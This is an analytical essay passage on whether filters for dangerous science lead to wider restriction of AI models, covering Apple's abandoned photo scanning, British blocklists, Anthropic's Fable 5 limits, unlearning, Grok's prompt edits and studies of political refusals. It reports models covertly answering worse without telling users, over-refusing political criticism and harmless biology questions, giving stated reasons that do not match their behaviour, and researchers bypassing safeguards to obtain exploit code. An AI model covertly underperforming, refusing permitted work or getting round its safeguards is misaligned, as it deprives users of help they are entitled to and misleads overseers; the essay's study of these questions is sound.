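### An abandoned filter and a narrow list

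In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud against hashes of known child abuse images. Campaigners objected that governments would demand searches for other things. EFF, an American digital rights group, quoted Vladimir Cortés of the free-expression organisation Article 19, who expected governments to use such systems to "silence dissent and critical expression". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied that people constantly use the slippery slope argument to stop progress, as though privacy were the only thing at stake, while thousands of children suffer abuse online every day.

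Apple postponed the plan in early September 2021 (Rosenzweig, 2021, *Apple Client-Side Scanning Takes A Pause*) and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained in a letter to a child safety group that it feared scanning would give data thieves new openings and could lead to bulk surveillance and demands to search other messaging systems (IAPP, 2023, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*). TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* quotes Apple's warning of "a slippery slope of unintended consequences".

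Companies rarely adopt their critics' argument so openly. But because the scanner never ran, the decision is evidence only of what Apple feared, not of what governments would have done. Apple also had a reputation for privacy to protect. Much of the objection was to searching private photographs, which a developer filtering public web pages does not do. If the critics were wrong, Apple gave up a way of finding abuse images for no benefit.

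The IWF's filter list has stayed narrow while others widened the use of the technology around it. When the High Court described the list in 2014, ten years after Cleanfeed's launch, it still consisted of addresses with images of child abuse. The IWF has also kept a list of hashes since 2015. Its *All-time hash data* describes that list as covering child sexual abuse imagery and explains that a person grades every item.

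Cleanfeed's use expanded despite the IWF's restraint because the studios bypassed the IWF, obtaining a court order and sending BT the addresses they wanted blocked. Similarly, an independent board of biologists could keep its definition of hazardous pathogens narrow for decades while the developer that applies it accepts a separate list from its lawyers. A rule that limits only the list of pathogens leaves the developer free to use the same software on other material.

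### Who could widen each filter

| System | Who can widen it | Who can see what it blocks | Work needed for one more entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| British website blocking | A judge, or a company acting under a judge's order | The IWF list is encrypted; rulings are public, but some criteria are confidential | A few hundred pounds for Sky in 2014, plus about £14,000 in legal costs if the site needs a new order |
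| Russian registers | Legislators add categories and officials add sites | The laws are public | An official decision, with no court needed for political material |
| GIFCT database | The forum and its members | Members hold codes that nobody can read as text or pictures | One new code |
| Apple's plan | Apple, possibly under government pressure | Users could not have read the codes | One new code |

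The clearest difference between Russia's blocking, which became political, and the British court orders, which did not, is who decides. A British applicant has to satisfy a judge that somebody is breaking the law and that a block is proportionate, whereas a Russian prosecutor can have a site blocked without going to a judge. Technical ease cannot explain why the outcomes differed, because adding an entry is easy in every row of the table. Secrecy does not explain it either, since Russia added its political categories through public laws while the IWF's encrypted list stayed narrow. The two governments also differed in how much they wanted to silence their opponents, and two countries are too few to separate the effect of courts from that of political will.

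Secrecy matters more when a filter makes a mistake. In August 2013 BT and Virgin blocked the website of the Radio Times, a television listings magazine, because it shared an IP address with a site that the Premier League wanted blocked. The mistake took four days to fix. British providers commonly send customers who try to reach a blocked site to a page that explains the block, so they know the site is blocked and whom to ask about it. A user whose upload matches a hash may have less information.

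### Why a model is harder to extend than a blocklist

Once someone decides to block a site, the internet provider's equipment can start blocking it within minutes. The staff work takes a little longer. In 2014, TalkTalk needed about two hours from its legal team and two and a half from an engineer for each new order. The provider can remove a block just as easily.

Widening a pretraining filter, by contrast, means retraining the model, so a judge who ordered a developer to remove a subject from pretraining data would have to wait for the next model or impose a very large expense. Mistakes would also last far longer than the four days the Radio Times was missing.

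Output filters are much more like Cleanfeed, because the operator can change them while people are using the service, so most of the lesson of the British cases applies to them. A company that already checks every answer for weapons knowledge would struggle to convince a court that it can't check them for something else.

The company could still object on grounds of accuracy. Cleanfeed blocks by address, so it can block a pirate site in the same way as an abuse site. To recognise defamation or a banned sermon, the company would need a new classifier, which would make its own errors. A keyword filter would be enough, though, for a specific name or title.

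Pretraining filters most resemble blocklists when a developer leaves out whole websites. A developer could add a court's list of pirate sites or a ministry's list of extremist sites directly to the software that cleans data for its next model, without a new classifier or a hazard filter. Chinese rules already require this for information the authorities block.

An AI company's legal position may also be weaker than BT's. The Supreme Court made rights-holders pay for blocking because an internet provider only carries other people's material, and it noted that companies which store material might deserve different treatment. An AI developer chooses, copies and stores the text its model learns from. A court might therefore see it as less innocent than an internet provider and be more willing to make it pay for removing what it had collected.

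## Commercially inconvenient and copyrighted content in AI models

In Britain, film studios and a drug company had to go to court to get websites blocked. An AI developer can restrict its own model without anyone's permission, so a commercial motive could be enough for it to widen a filter. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with filters for dangerous science and hidden limits on helping people build advanced AI models.

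Copyright gives developers another commercial reason to remove content. Researchers were trying to make a language model forget the Harry Potter novels before they applied unlearning to weapons science, so in this case the order of events counts against the slippery-slope argument.

### What Anthropic restricted

Anthropic announced its Mythos class of models in April 2026 but kept them from the public, partly because they were so good at getting past software security. In June it released a new Mythos model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, explains that Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone else. The two have identical parameters, but Fable 5 adds classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model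 on Claude's answers.

When one of these classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead and the app tells the user about the switch. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, which could not complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Companies that connect their software directly to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

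All of these are limits on use. Fable still contains whatever it learned about viruses and software flaws, and a vetted customer can access much of it through Mythos 5.

Anthropic initially set very broad limits on Fable. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model the day after launch. On a standard coding test, 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts also set off a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3 per cent on the test, compared with 88 per cent for Mythos 5.

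The restriction that caused the trouble was on page 13 of a 319-page document. It covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the software that prepares pretraining data, spreading a training run across many machines, or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer requests for help with this work, but less well, and nobody would tell the user.

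Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's newsletter review of the document, quotes the original, which listed three methods: changing the user's prompt, steering vectors (which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works), and a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

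### Safety or competition?

Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It was worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other companies build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, although it said it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but technical limits would also stop the people most willing to ignore those terms.

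Critics thought the limits had more to do with competition than safety. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, noted that Anthropic openly sent people to a weaker model for biology and cybersecurity. He asked why it didn't do the same for AI research if helping with that was also a safety problem.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour.

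Howard's objection is strong against the aim of slowing AI down, because the leading company would not be slowing down. It is weaker against the aim of keeping powerful tools from careless developers if you believe Anthropic is more careful than they are, though Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

Anthropic later gave a technical answer to Lambert's question. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be broad enough to catch their workarounds. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false positives, and a company can release it sooner. This explains the secrecy, but the same reasoning would apply equally well to a restriction with a purely commercial purpose.

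The revised document's section on safeguards presents the limits as a response to the risks of faster AI development, but a later heading calls them "competitive use safeguards". At least some people at Anthropic apparently thought of them partly in commercial terms. thezvi suspects both motives and considers either one legitimate, since a company may reasonably refuse to help rivals copy its product.

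### What changed after the complaints

Anthropic backed down and apologised within two days. Fable began sending flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it already did for biology requests. The company warned that visible safeguards would catch more harmless requests, at least until it improved the classifiers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) points out that the restriction remained and only its disclosure had changed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Chinese developers might find it nearly impossible to use the new model to speed up their own work. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals (Willison, 2026).

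The list of justifications also grew. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson cited national security as well as the terms of service. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their own.

That reason is much broader than preventing mass-casualty weapons. A great deal of ordinary engineering could help an adversary's economy, so the reason has the excess breadth that Schauer warned about. Anthropic applied it only to a narrow set of AI tasks, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work was unaffected.

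Secrecy harmed even people the limits didn't affect. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable was degrading its work on running AI models efficiently, according to The Next Web. Users could not tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary bad answer. thezvi argued that a visible restriction affecting ten times as many requests would do less harm than a hidden one that made everybody suspicious.

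Critics could object within hours because Anthropic had described the limits in a public document, even if few people would have read to page 13 unprompted. A developer that imposed the same limits without disclosing them might have faced no complaints.

### How much the hazard filters contributed

The first version of the limits was hidden. It let the model answer but made it worse at the task, whereas Anthropic's bioweapons filter stops the model from answering. Anthropic therefore did not build the limits by adding a subject to that filter, but it still needed a way to recognise the relevant requests, and its experience with classifiers presumably helped.

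The second version did use the arrangement already in place for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic announced the change a day after launch and promised to make it that week. This supports the critics' view that developers can quickly extend an output filter to a new subject. In this case, though, the arrangement replaced a more secretive restriction, so it left users better informed.

The motive did not depend on hazard filtering either. Anthropic says bans on using a model to build competitors are standard across the industry. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that thinks rivals are copying its model on that scale will probably pay for a technical defence with or without a bioweapons filter. In the threshold model, such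 a company already values the restriction enough to act.

The public reaction is some of the only direct evidence on the attitude-altering slope, in which accepting one restriction makes people readier to accept another. Lambert found the biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but thought Anthropic had the right to impose them. He did not accept similar limits on AI research. Goldman reports that the critics also included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. These people had accepted or even supported hazard filtering, but still objected to restrictions on AI research.

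But much of their anger was about the secrecy. Anthropic dealt with that but kept a restriction that might have caused more argument if it had been visible from the start. After the change, thezvi considered the matter mostly solved. Someone who has already seen a notice that a weaker model is answering a biology question is likely to find the same notice routine on another topic, which is roughly how Volokh expects small steps to win acceptance. This is only one episode, and most of the reaction came from researchers on social media, so it cannot show how the wider public would respond.

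### Wider for programmers, narrower for patients

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

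Anthropic tested eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones, and all of them could produce the code demonstration. The company still worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

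The government could get this result without a law about what AI models may discuss because it had the power to take a product off the market, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to satisfy it quickly. The change stayed within cybersecurity, but a government could use the same pressure over another subject. The government's power came from export controls, though, and would have existed even if Fable had launched without filters.

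By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a change that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. People asking Fable about their symptoms or laboratory results were now much less likely to be handed to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

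The 85 per cent figure measures how often the filter interrupted people, and everyday health questions are far more common than questions about designing molecules. Fable continued to hand over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Before Fable, the company's classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, so even after the August change, Anthropic's best public model had a broader biology filter than its predecessors.

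Anthropic attributes the breadth of Fable's filter to the model's greater abilities. Its tests suggested that Fable could give a malicious actor help unavailable elsewhere, and it chose to release the model early with a crude filter rather than wait weeks or months for a precise one. If that is right, developers will tend to release more capable models with broader filters, which they will then narrow under pressure from customers.

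The next release partly fits this pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the same biology safeguards as before. In cybersecurity, everyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. But Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

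Customers helped to narrow the biology filter because they could see when it blocked them. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes the excessive blocking as a running joke. Anthropic asked users to report mistakes, and it loses business whenever a doctor gives up on Fable. A gap in pretraining data would produce few such complaints, so a pretraining filter probably would not narrow as quickly.

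### Unlearning began with privacy and copyright

Computer scientists were trying to make models forget things well before people worried about chatbots and bioweapons. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. They wanted systems to forget a person's data on request, and to recover from attackers planting misleading examples in the training data. European privacy law soon gave companies another reason to be interested by letting people demand the erasure of their personal data.

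Large language models brought copyright into the subject. In October 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published "Who's Harry Potter?", which describes an attempt to remove knowledge of J. K. Rowling's books from a version of Meta's Llama 2.

The researchers first trained a copy of the model further on the Harry Potter books. If this copy predicted a word much more confidently than the original did, the word was probably specific to the series. They also replaced distinctive names and expressions in the text with generic ones, to find out what a model that had not been trained on the books might write. They then trained the original model to give these generic continuations. This took about one hour of computing on a single graphics chip, compared with more than 184,000 such hours for the original training. Afterwards, the model had apparently lost most of its ability to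 discuss Hogwarts, and its scores on general tests had barely changed.

The model had retained more of the books than it seemed to. In 2024 other researchers extracted details of them from it. Researchers trying to remove weapons knowledge from models later ran into the same problem.

In March 2024, five months after the Harry Potter paper, a large group of academics and AI safety researchers published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also published an unlearning method for removing that knowledge from models. The method was new, but the goal of making a trained model forget a chosen subject came from earlier work on privacy and copyright.

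Hazard filtering therefore cannot have introduced the idea of using unlearning to remove copyrighted material, but it may have sped up later work. Researchers who remove weapons knowledge from models need methods that withstand a determined attacker, and publishers could benefit from those methods too. Because the two fields influence each other, it is hard to say how much each has contributed to the other.

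### What copyright holders actually get

Copyright protects an author's expression, not the underlying facts and ideas. A novelist can object if a chatbot reproduces a chapter of her book, but not if it merely names her hero. Developers can therefore satisfy many copyright complaints without removing information about a subject from a model, and most of their methods draw little on hazard filtering.

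The simplest way to keep material out of a model is to exclude it from training when its owner asks. Website operators can put instructions for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt. Anthropic says that its crawler, the program that collects web pages for training, follows these instructions and stays out of pages that require a password. A 2019 European Union directive also lets copyright owners opt their work out of commercial text and data mining. An opt-out of this kind removes everything on a site, including its political reporting, and needs no classifier. If many serious newspapers opt out, a larger share of the political material used to train models will come from the sites that remain.

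Licensing brings some copyrighted material back. OpenAI, for instance, has signed agreements with the Associated Press and News Corp. Publishers that want to be paid for their work don't benefit from a filter that permanently removes it, so part of the commercial pressure from copyright is to include the material.

Developers also use output filters to prevent verbatim copying. GitHub added one to Copilot, its programming assistant, in 2022. Users can set it to suppress suggestions that match about 150 characters of publicly available code. The filter compares strings of text regardless of their subject, so a bioweapons classifier would not have helped GitHub build it.

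Courts and settlements have mostly dealt with copies of works and with what models produce:

| Date | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Music publishers and Anthropic | Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing song lyrics and apply them to new models |
| September 2025 | Authors and Anthropic | A judge gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement that required Anthropic to destroy its files of pirated books |
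| November 2025 | GEMA and OpenAI | A Munich court ruled that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies inside the model, and granted an injunction |
| November 2025 | Warner Music and Suno | Suno said it would introduce licensed music models in 2026 and retire its existing ones |

Of these, the authors' settlement involved the most money, but it did not require Anthropic to remove anything from a trained model. The Munich ruling goes further in principle. If a model's parameters contain an unlawful copy, blocking the lyrics in its answers may not be enough, and the developer might have to make the model unlearn them or retrain it. The High Court in London took a different view the same month, holding that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store them.

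Suno's promise to retire its models is the most drastic result in the table, and Suno generates music and had no bioweapons filter to extend. The legal pressure in these cases came from the copying of protected works and did not depend on any developer having shown that it could filter out virology.

### Criticism of the developer, and names it would prefer to avoid

The clearest case of a developer suppressing criticism of its own leadership involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company removed the instruction.

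Like other changes to a system prompt, this one did not depend on hazard filtering. The incident also shows that a written policy gives little protection when one employee can change the prompt without review.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to produce certain people's names. OpenAI most likely blocked most of these names because it feared defamation and privacy claims. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged another name, David Mayer, by mistake. The blocks also prevented ChatGPT from naming anyone else who shared a listed name.

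There appears to be no documented case of a developer deleting criticism of itself, or information about its rivals, from pretraining data. The Fable limits made it harder for rivals to use Claude in their work but did not stop Claude from describing those rivals or their products.

The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because articles missing from the pretraining data would not leave the kind of clues that exposed the Grok instruction and the blocked names. Users found the instruction by getting the chatbot to reveal its prompt, and they found the blocked names because conversations stopped mid-sentence.

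## Political and religious demands on models outside China

The Grok instruction that users exposed in February 2025 shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from one accusation. Musk has since tried to change the chatbot's politics more broadly, and the US government has set political conditions for the models it buys. If hazard filtering makes such demands easier, we would expect some of the people making them to have reused its classifiers, or at least cited it as a precedent.

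### An owner who disagreed with his chatbot

Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disliked, on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Ball and Hackemann report that the chatbot's tone shifted soon afterwards, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. In 2025, the New York Times asked successive versions of Grok the same political questions. By July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, though the answers to about a third had moved to the left.

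In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Ball and Hackemann treat this as a deliberate attempt to promote Musk's agenda. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts. That July, updates that included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led Grok, presumably against xAI's wishes, to praise Hitler and dispute the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

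In June 2025 Musk said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result. If the "errors" included well-supported facts or opinions that Musk rejects, xAI would be filtering pretraining data for more than dangerous science, and users would find removal at that stage hardest to detect. Neither his announcement nor the shifts in Grok's answers show that xAI carried out the plan, since a new system prompt could have produced those shifts.

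Musk could change Grok's answers by editing a few sentences, so a bioweapons filter would have been little help to him. Rewriting the training data would cost far more, but it would mainly require a general-purpose language model told what to count as true. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar technique when they had a language model rewrite biology papers as lectures and exams. But developers rewrite text for many other purposes, so xAI would not have needed to learn the technique from research on filtering dangerous science.

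### Conditions on what the US government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). Models must be truthful about facts and admit uncertainty. They must also be politically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

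The definition of neutrality is itself political. Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma that models must not favour, and his description of DEI in AI includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A supplier worried about losing a contract might limit its model's answers on those subjects.

Trump did not ask anyone to delete text from pretraining data. Suppliers can meet the disclosure part of the neutrality rule in his order by revealing their system prompts or test results. The order applies only to federal purchases, and Trump wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A company could therefore use a separate system prompt for federal agencies and leave the one for its other customers unchanged.

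*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask each supplier for its usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask what kinds of output the supplier's safety filters restrict, and whether the supplier has modified the model to comply with another government's rules. The answers could reveal some of the filtering that critics worry about, at least to officials. Hickok (2026) objected that OMB was letting suppliers evaluate themselves.

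OMB's guidance also expires after two years unless the OMB director decides otherwise, and extending it would presumably be easy. Few of the other restrictions described so far have a fixed end date.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, went further in a draft contract clause in March 2026. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, but they might have had to switch off output filters. Read literally, the clause could have applied to a bioweapons filter that a developer had adopted voluntarily. Here a government making political demands was also pushing against hazard filtering.

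The draft would also have required suppliers to carry out, as far as possible, any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract. A later administration could then have added conditions without negotiating a new clause. This requirement is closer to what critics of hazard filtering fear, and Volokh warns about this kind of reusable legal power. But GSA proposed to create it through procurement, without relying on any rule about weapons.

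GSA tightened the political section of its proposed clause in June. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, suppliers would have had to "ensure" neutrality instead of making commercial efforts towards it. GSA dropped the reference to DEI but listed training-data selection and fine-tuning among the ways that ideology could enter a model, so an official demand now extended to pretraining. GSA wanted to stop suppliers from choosing data to promote an ideology, but a cautious supplier might have responded by removing contentious text.

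Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had serious objections to the revised draft, including its neutrality principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then removed the list of principles. The final clause requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

The US General Services Administration's shortened clause on buying AI still lets agencies test models for "unsolicited ideological content", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group EFF worried that officials could use that phrase to reject a supplier whose content they considered ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause reduced the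 opportunity for political abuse but did not remove it.

Companies and campaigners could fight the clause because GSA published its drafts and took comments twice. They would have had no such chance if an official had phoned a developer and asked it to change its prompt.

The Pentagon followed in October 2026 with contract templates for applying Trump's principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's procurement chief called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the purchase.

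These documents are good evidence of what officials wanted, but they do not establish that any developer changed a model in response. The order, OMB's guidance and GSA's March draft do not mention removing dangerous science from models, either as a precedent or as a source of tools. Trump complained about developers' efforts to make models more inclusive. His examples included an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, and a chatbot that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

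There may be an attitude-altering slope here, in which one policy makes people more willing to accept the next, but it began with companies adjusting models to suit one set of values. Once people had seen that, it was easier for a government to demand a different adjustment. Companies would have set this example even if they had never filtered out any virology.

### Russia, India and other governments

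Ball and Hackemann name Russia, Belarus, Iran, Thailand and Vietnam among the countries where governments have reportedly intervened in AI models or tried to develop their own in line with an official agenda. These examples show that interest in political control extends well beyond China, but Ball and Hackemann cover them in a single sentence and don't explain what each government did, at what stage or with what tools.

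In a November 2023 speech, Vladimir Putin complained that Western AI models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and he called for Russia to develop its own models. The speech does not show how Russian companies train their chatbots, so tests of the chatbots are more useful.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3 per cent were refusals. The researchers call these refusals censorship but do not claim that anyone intended them.

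The two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian. They also refused questions about people born in Russia more often than questions about people born elsewhere. YandexGPT offered a link to a web search when asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of a former US president.

Both Russian models often refused different questions in exactly the same words. Noels and colleagues took this as a sign that a separate filter replaces the model's answer with a prepared message. If they are right, Russian companies are blocking some political questions in much the same way as the Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested. Russia had been blocking political websites since 2014, so its companies had an obvious local precedent. The identical refusals are no reason to think they borrowed the method from a weapons filter.

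The researchers also counted omissions, which they called soft censorship, whenever a model left out an accusation or a form of praise that at least 80 per cent of the models had mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a good deal about them. This measure is weaker than the count of refusals because models that write short answers leave more out on every subject, and most of the models used for comparison were Western. For accusations of crimes in English-language answers, the models reached the 80 per cent threshold for only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

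Google lets software developers turn off most of Gemini's safety filters, which cover categories such as harassment and hate speech. In the study, Gemini refused considerably more questions about political figures with the filters at their default setting than with them turned off, especially when the figures were from the United States or other rich countries. The filters appear to have blocked political information by accident.

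But Noels and colleagues used a different version of Gemini for each setting, so the filters may not account for the whole difference. They also counted as a refusal at least one reasonable answer, that Michael Collins could be either the Irish revolutionary or the American astronaut. Even if a better-controlled test confirmed the effect, it would be evidence against broad filters for offensive content. A filter confined to mass-casualty weapons would probably not be triggered by a politician's biography.

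Democracies have made political demands too. In early 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the country's internet rules after Gemini gave an unflattering answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the government told platforms to keep their AI models from threatening the integrity of elections, and to get permission before releasing unreliable models. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after criticism from the industry.

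In between, Google said it was restricting Gemini's answers about elections in India. It had already announced election limits the previous December, so the minister's complaint may not have been the cause. A company can impose this kind of restriction without having filtered dangerous science out of its models.

### Criticising governments that punish criticism

A government's speech laws may affect chatbots even when nobody in that government has contacted the developer. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, investigated this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, it sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

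Two requests were for criticism, as a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job. The other two asked the model to justify violence against an authority or write a limerick about it.

The targets were leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or seldom enforce them. The board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

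| Type of request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Content about violence | 94% | 92% |

After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the board found that the odds of a model refusing to write criticism were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places as for the others. The estimate has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 2.75 to 27, because the board compared only ten places.

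Refusal rates varied widely between models. xAI's Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30 per cent of those about restrictive ones. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 16 and 59 per cent. Some of the board's other figures conflict, so company rankings based on the study may be unreliable. For example, the board says Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write criticism, but also lists a 25 per cent refusal rate for Taiwan.

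The board sent its requests from Australia, where all this criticism is legal, but Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes responded that it could not criticise any political leader, but it wrote the flyer all five times when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles. The board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to why it refused.

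The board could not determine the cause, but it was probably not a separate output filter. The board had turned off the optional content filters on the cloud services it used, and it received no refusals marked as moderation blocks. The most likely remaining causes are the training data and post-training.

State media in the training data may have contributed. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes the board's results alongside Waight and colleagues' research on state media in training data. However, the board asked its questions only in English, and official Chinese or Thai text should influence answers in English less than answers in those languages.

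Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with an average of 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. This makes it less likely that the models had simply learned which countries punish criticism. The model may have been reacting to the dispute between Taiwan and China, or treating the subject as sensitive more generally.

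Post-training might produce that kind of caution. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to write a flyer against the Chinese government partly because it could "put individuals at risk". The models also mentioned risk in 57 per cent of their rationales when they advised against protesting in restrictive places, compared with 12 per cent for permissive places. A developer that trains a model to avoid causing harm could unintentionally produce one that avoids helping dissidents.

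Training that affects more subjects than the developer intended is probably the most plausible way for safety work to cause political refusals outside China. It differs from the slippery slopes Volokh describes because nobody makes a second decision. But training against harm also covers self-harm, harassment, fraud and much else, so refusals about weapons may have contributed little or nothing to political ones.

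Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether they refuse requests about weapons, then asking both for the board's flyers. Grok 4 Fast rejected 73 per cent of the requests about violence but wrote all the political criticism, which is some evidence that the two kinds of refusal can be separated.

In its list of the ways developers influence their models, the board links to Chen and colleagues' experiment on filtering weapons information, but it does not suggest that such filtering caused the political refusals. If post-training caused the refusals, developers could reduce them by retraining the models' behaviour, without having to restore any missing knowledge. The board also wants developers to publish how they respond to governments' requests and to tell users when a law has affected an answer.

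### Chatbots with a religious standard

Some organisations have built chatbots to answer in line with a religion, and people can choose whether to use them. Magisterium AI, launched by the company Longbeard in 2023, uses Catholic Church documents to answer questions and cites them. Researchers in Qatar gave their Arabic model, Fanar, a component that looks up Islamic sources when someone asks a religious question. Both systems work largely by giving the model approved text, so their designers would have had little use for a classifier that filters out virology.

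A Catholic who asks Magisterium AI about divorce presumably wants the Church's answer. The developer limits the chatbot's sources, but this does not deprive anyone else of information. That would change if a government required every chatbot in the country to answer from the same documents.

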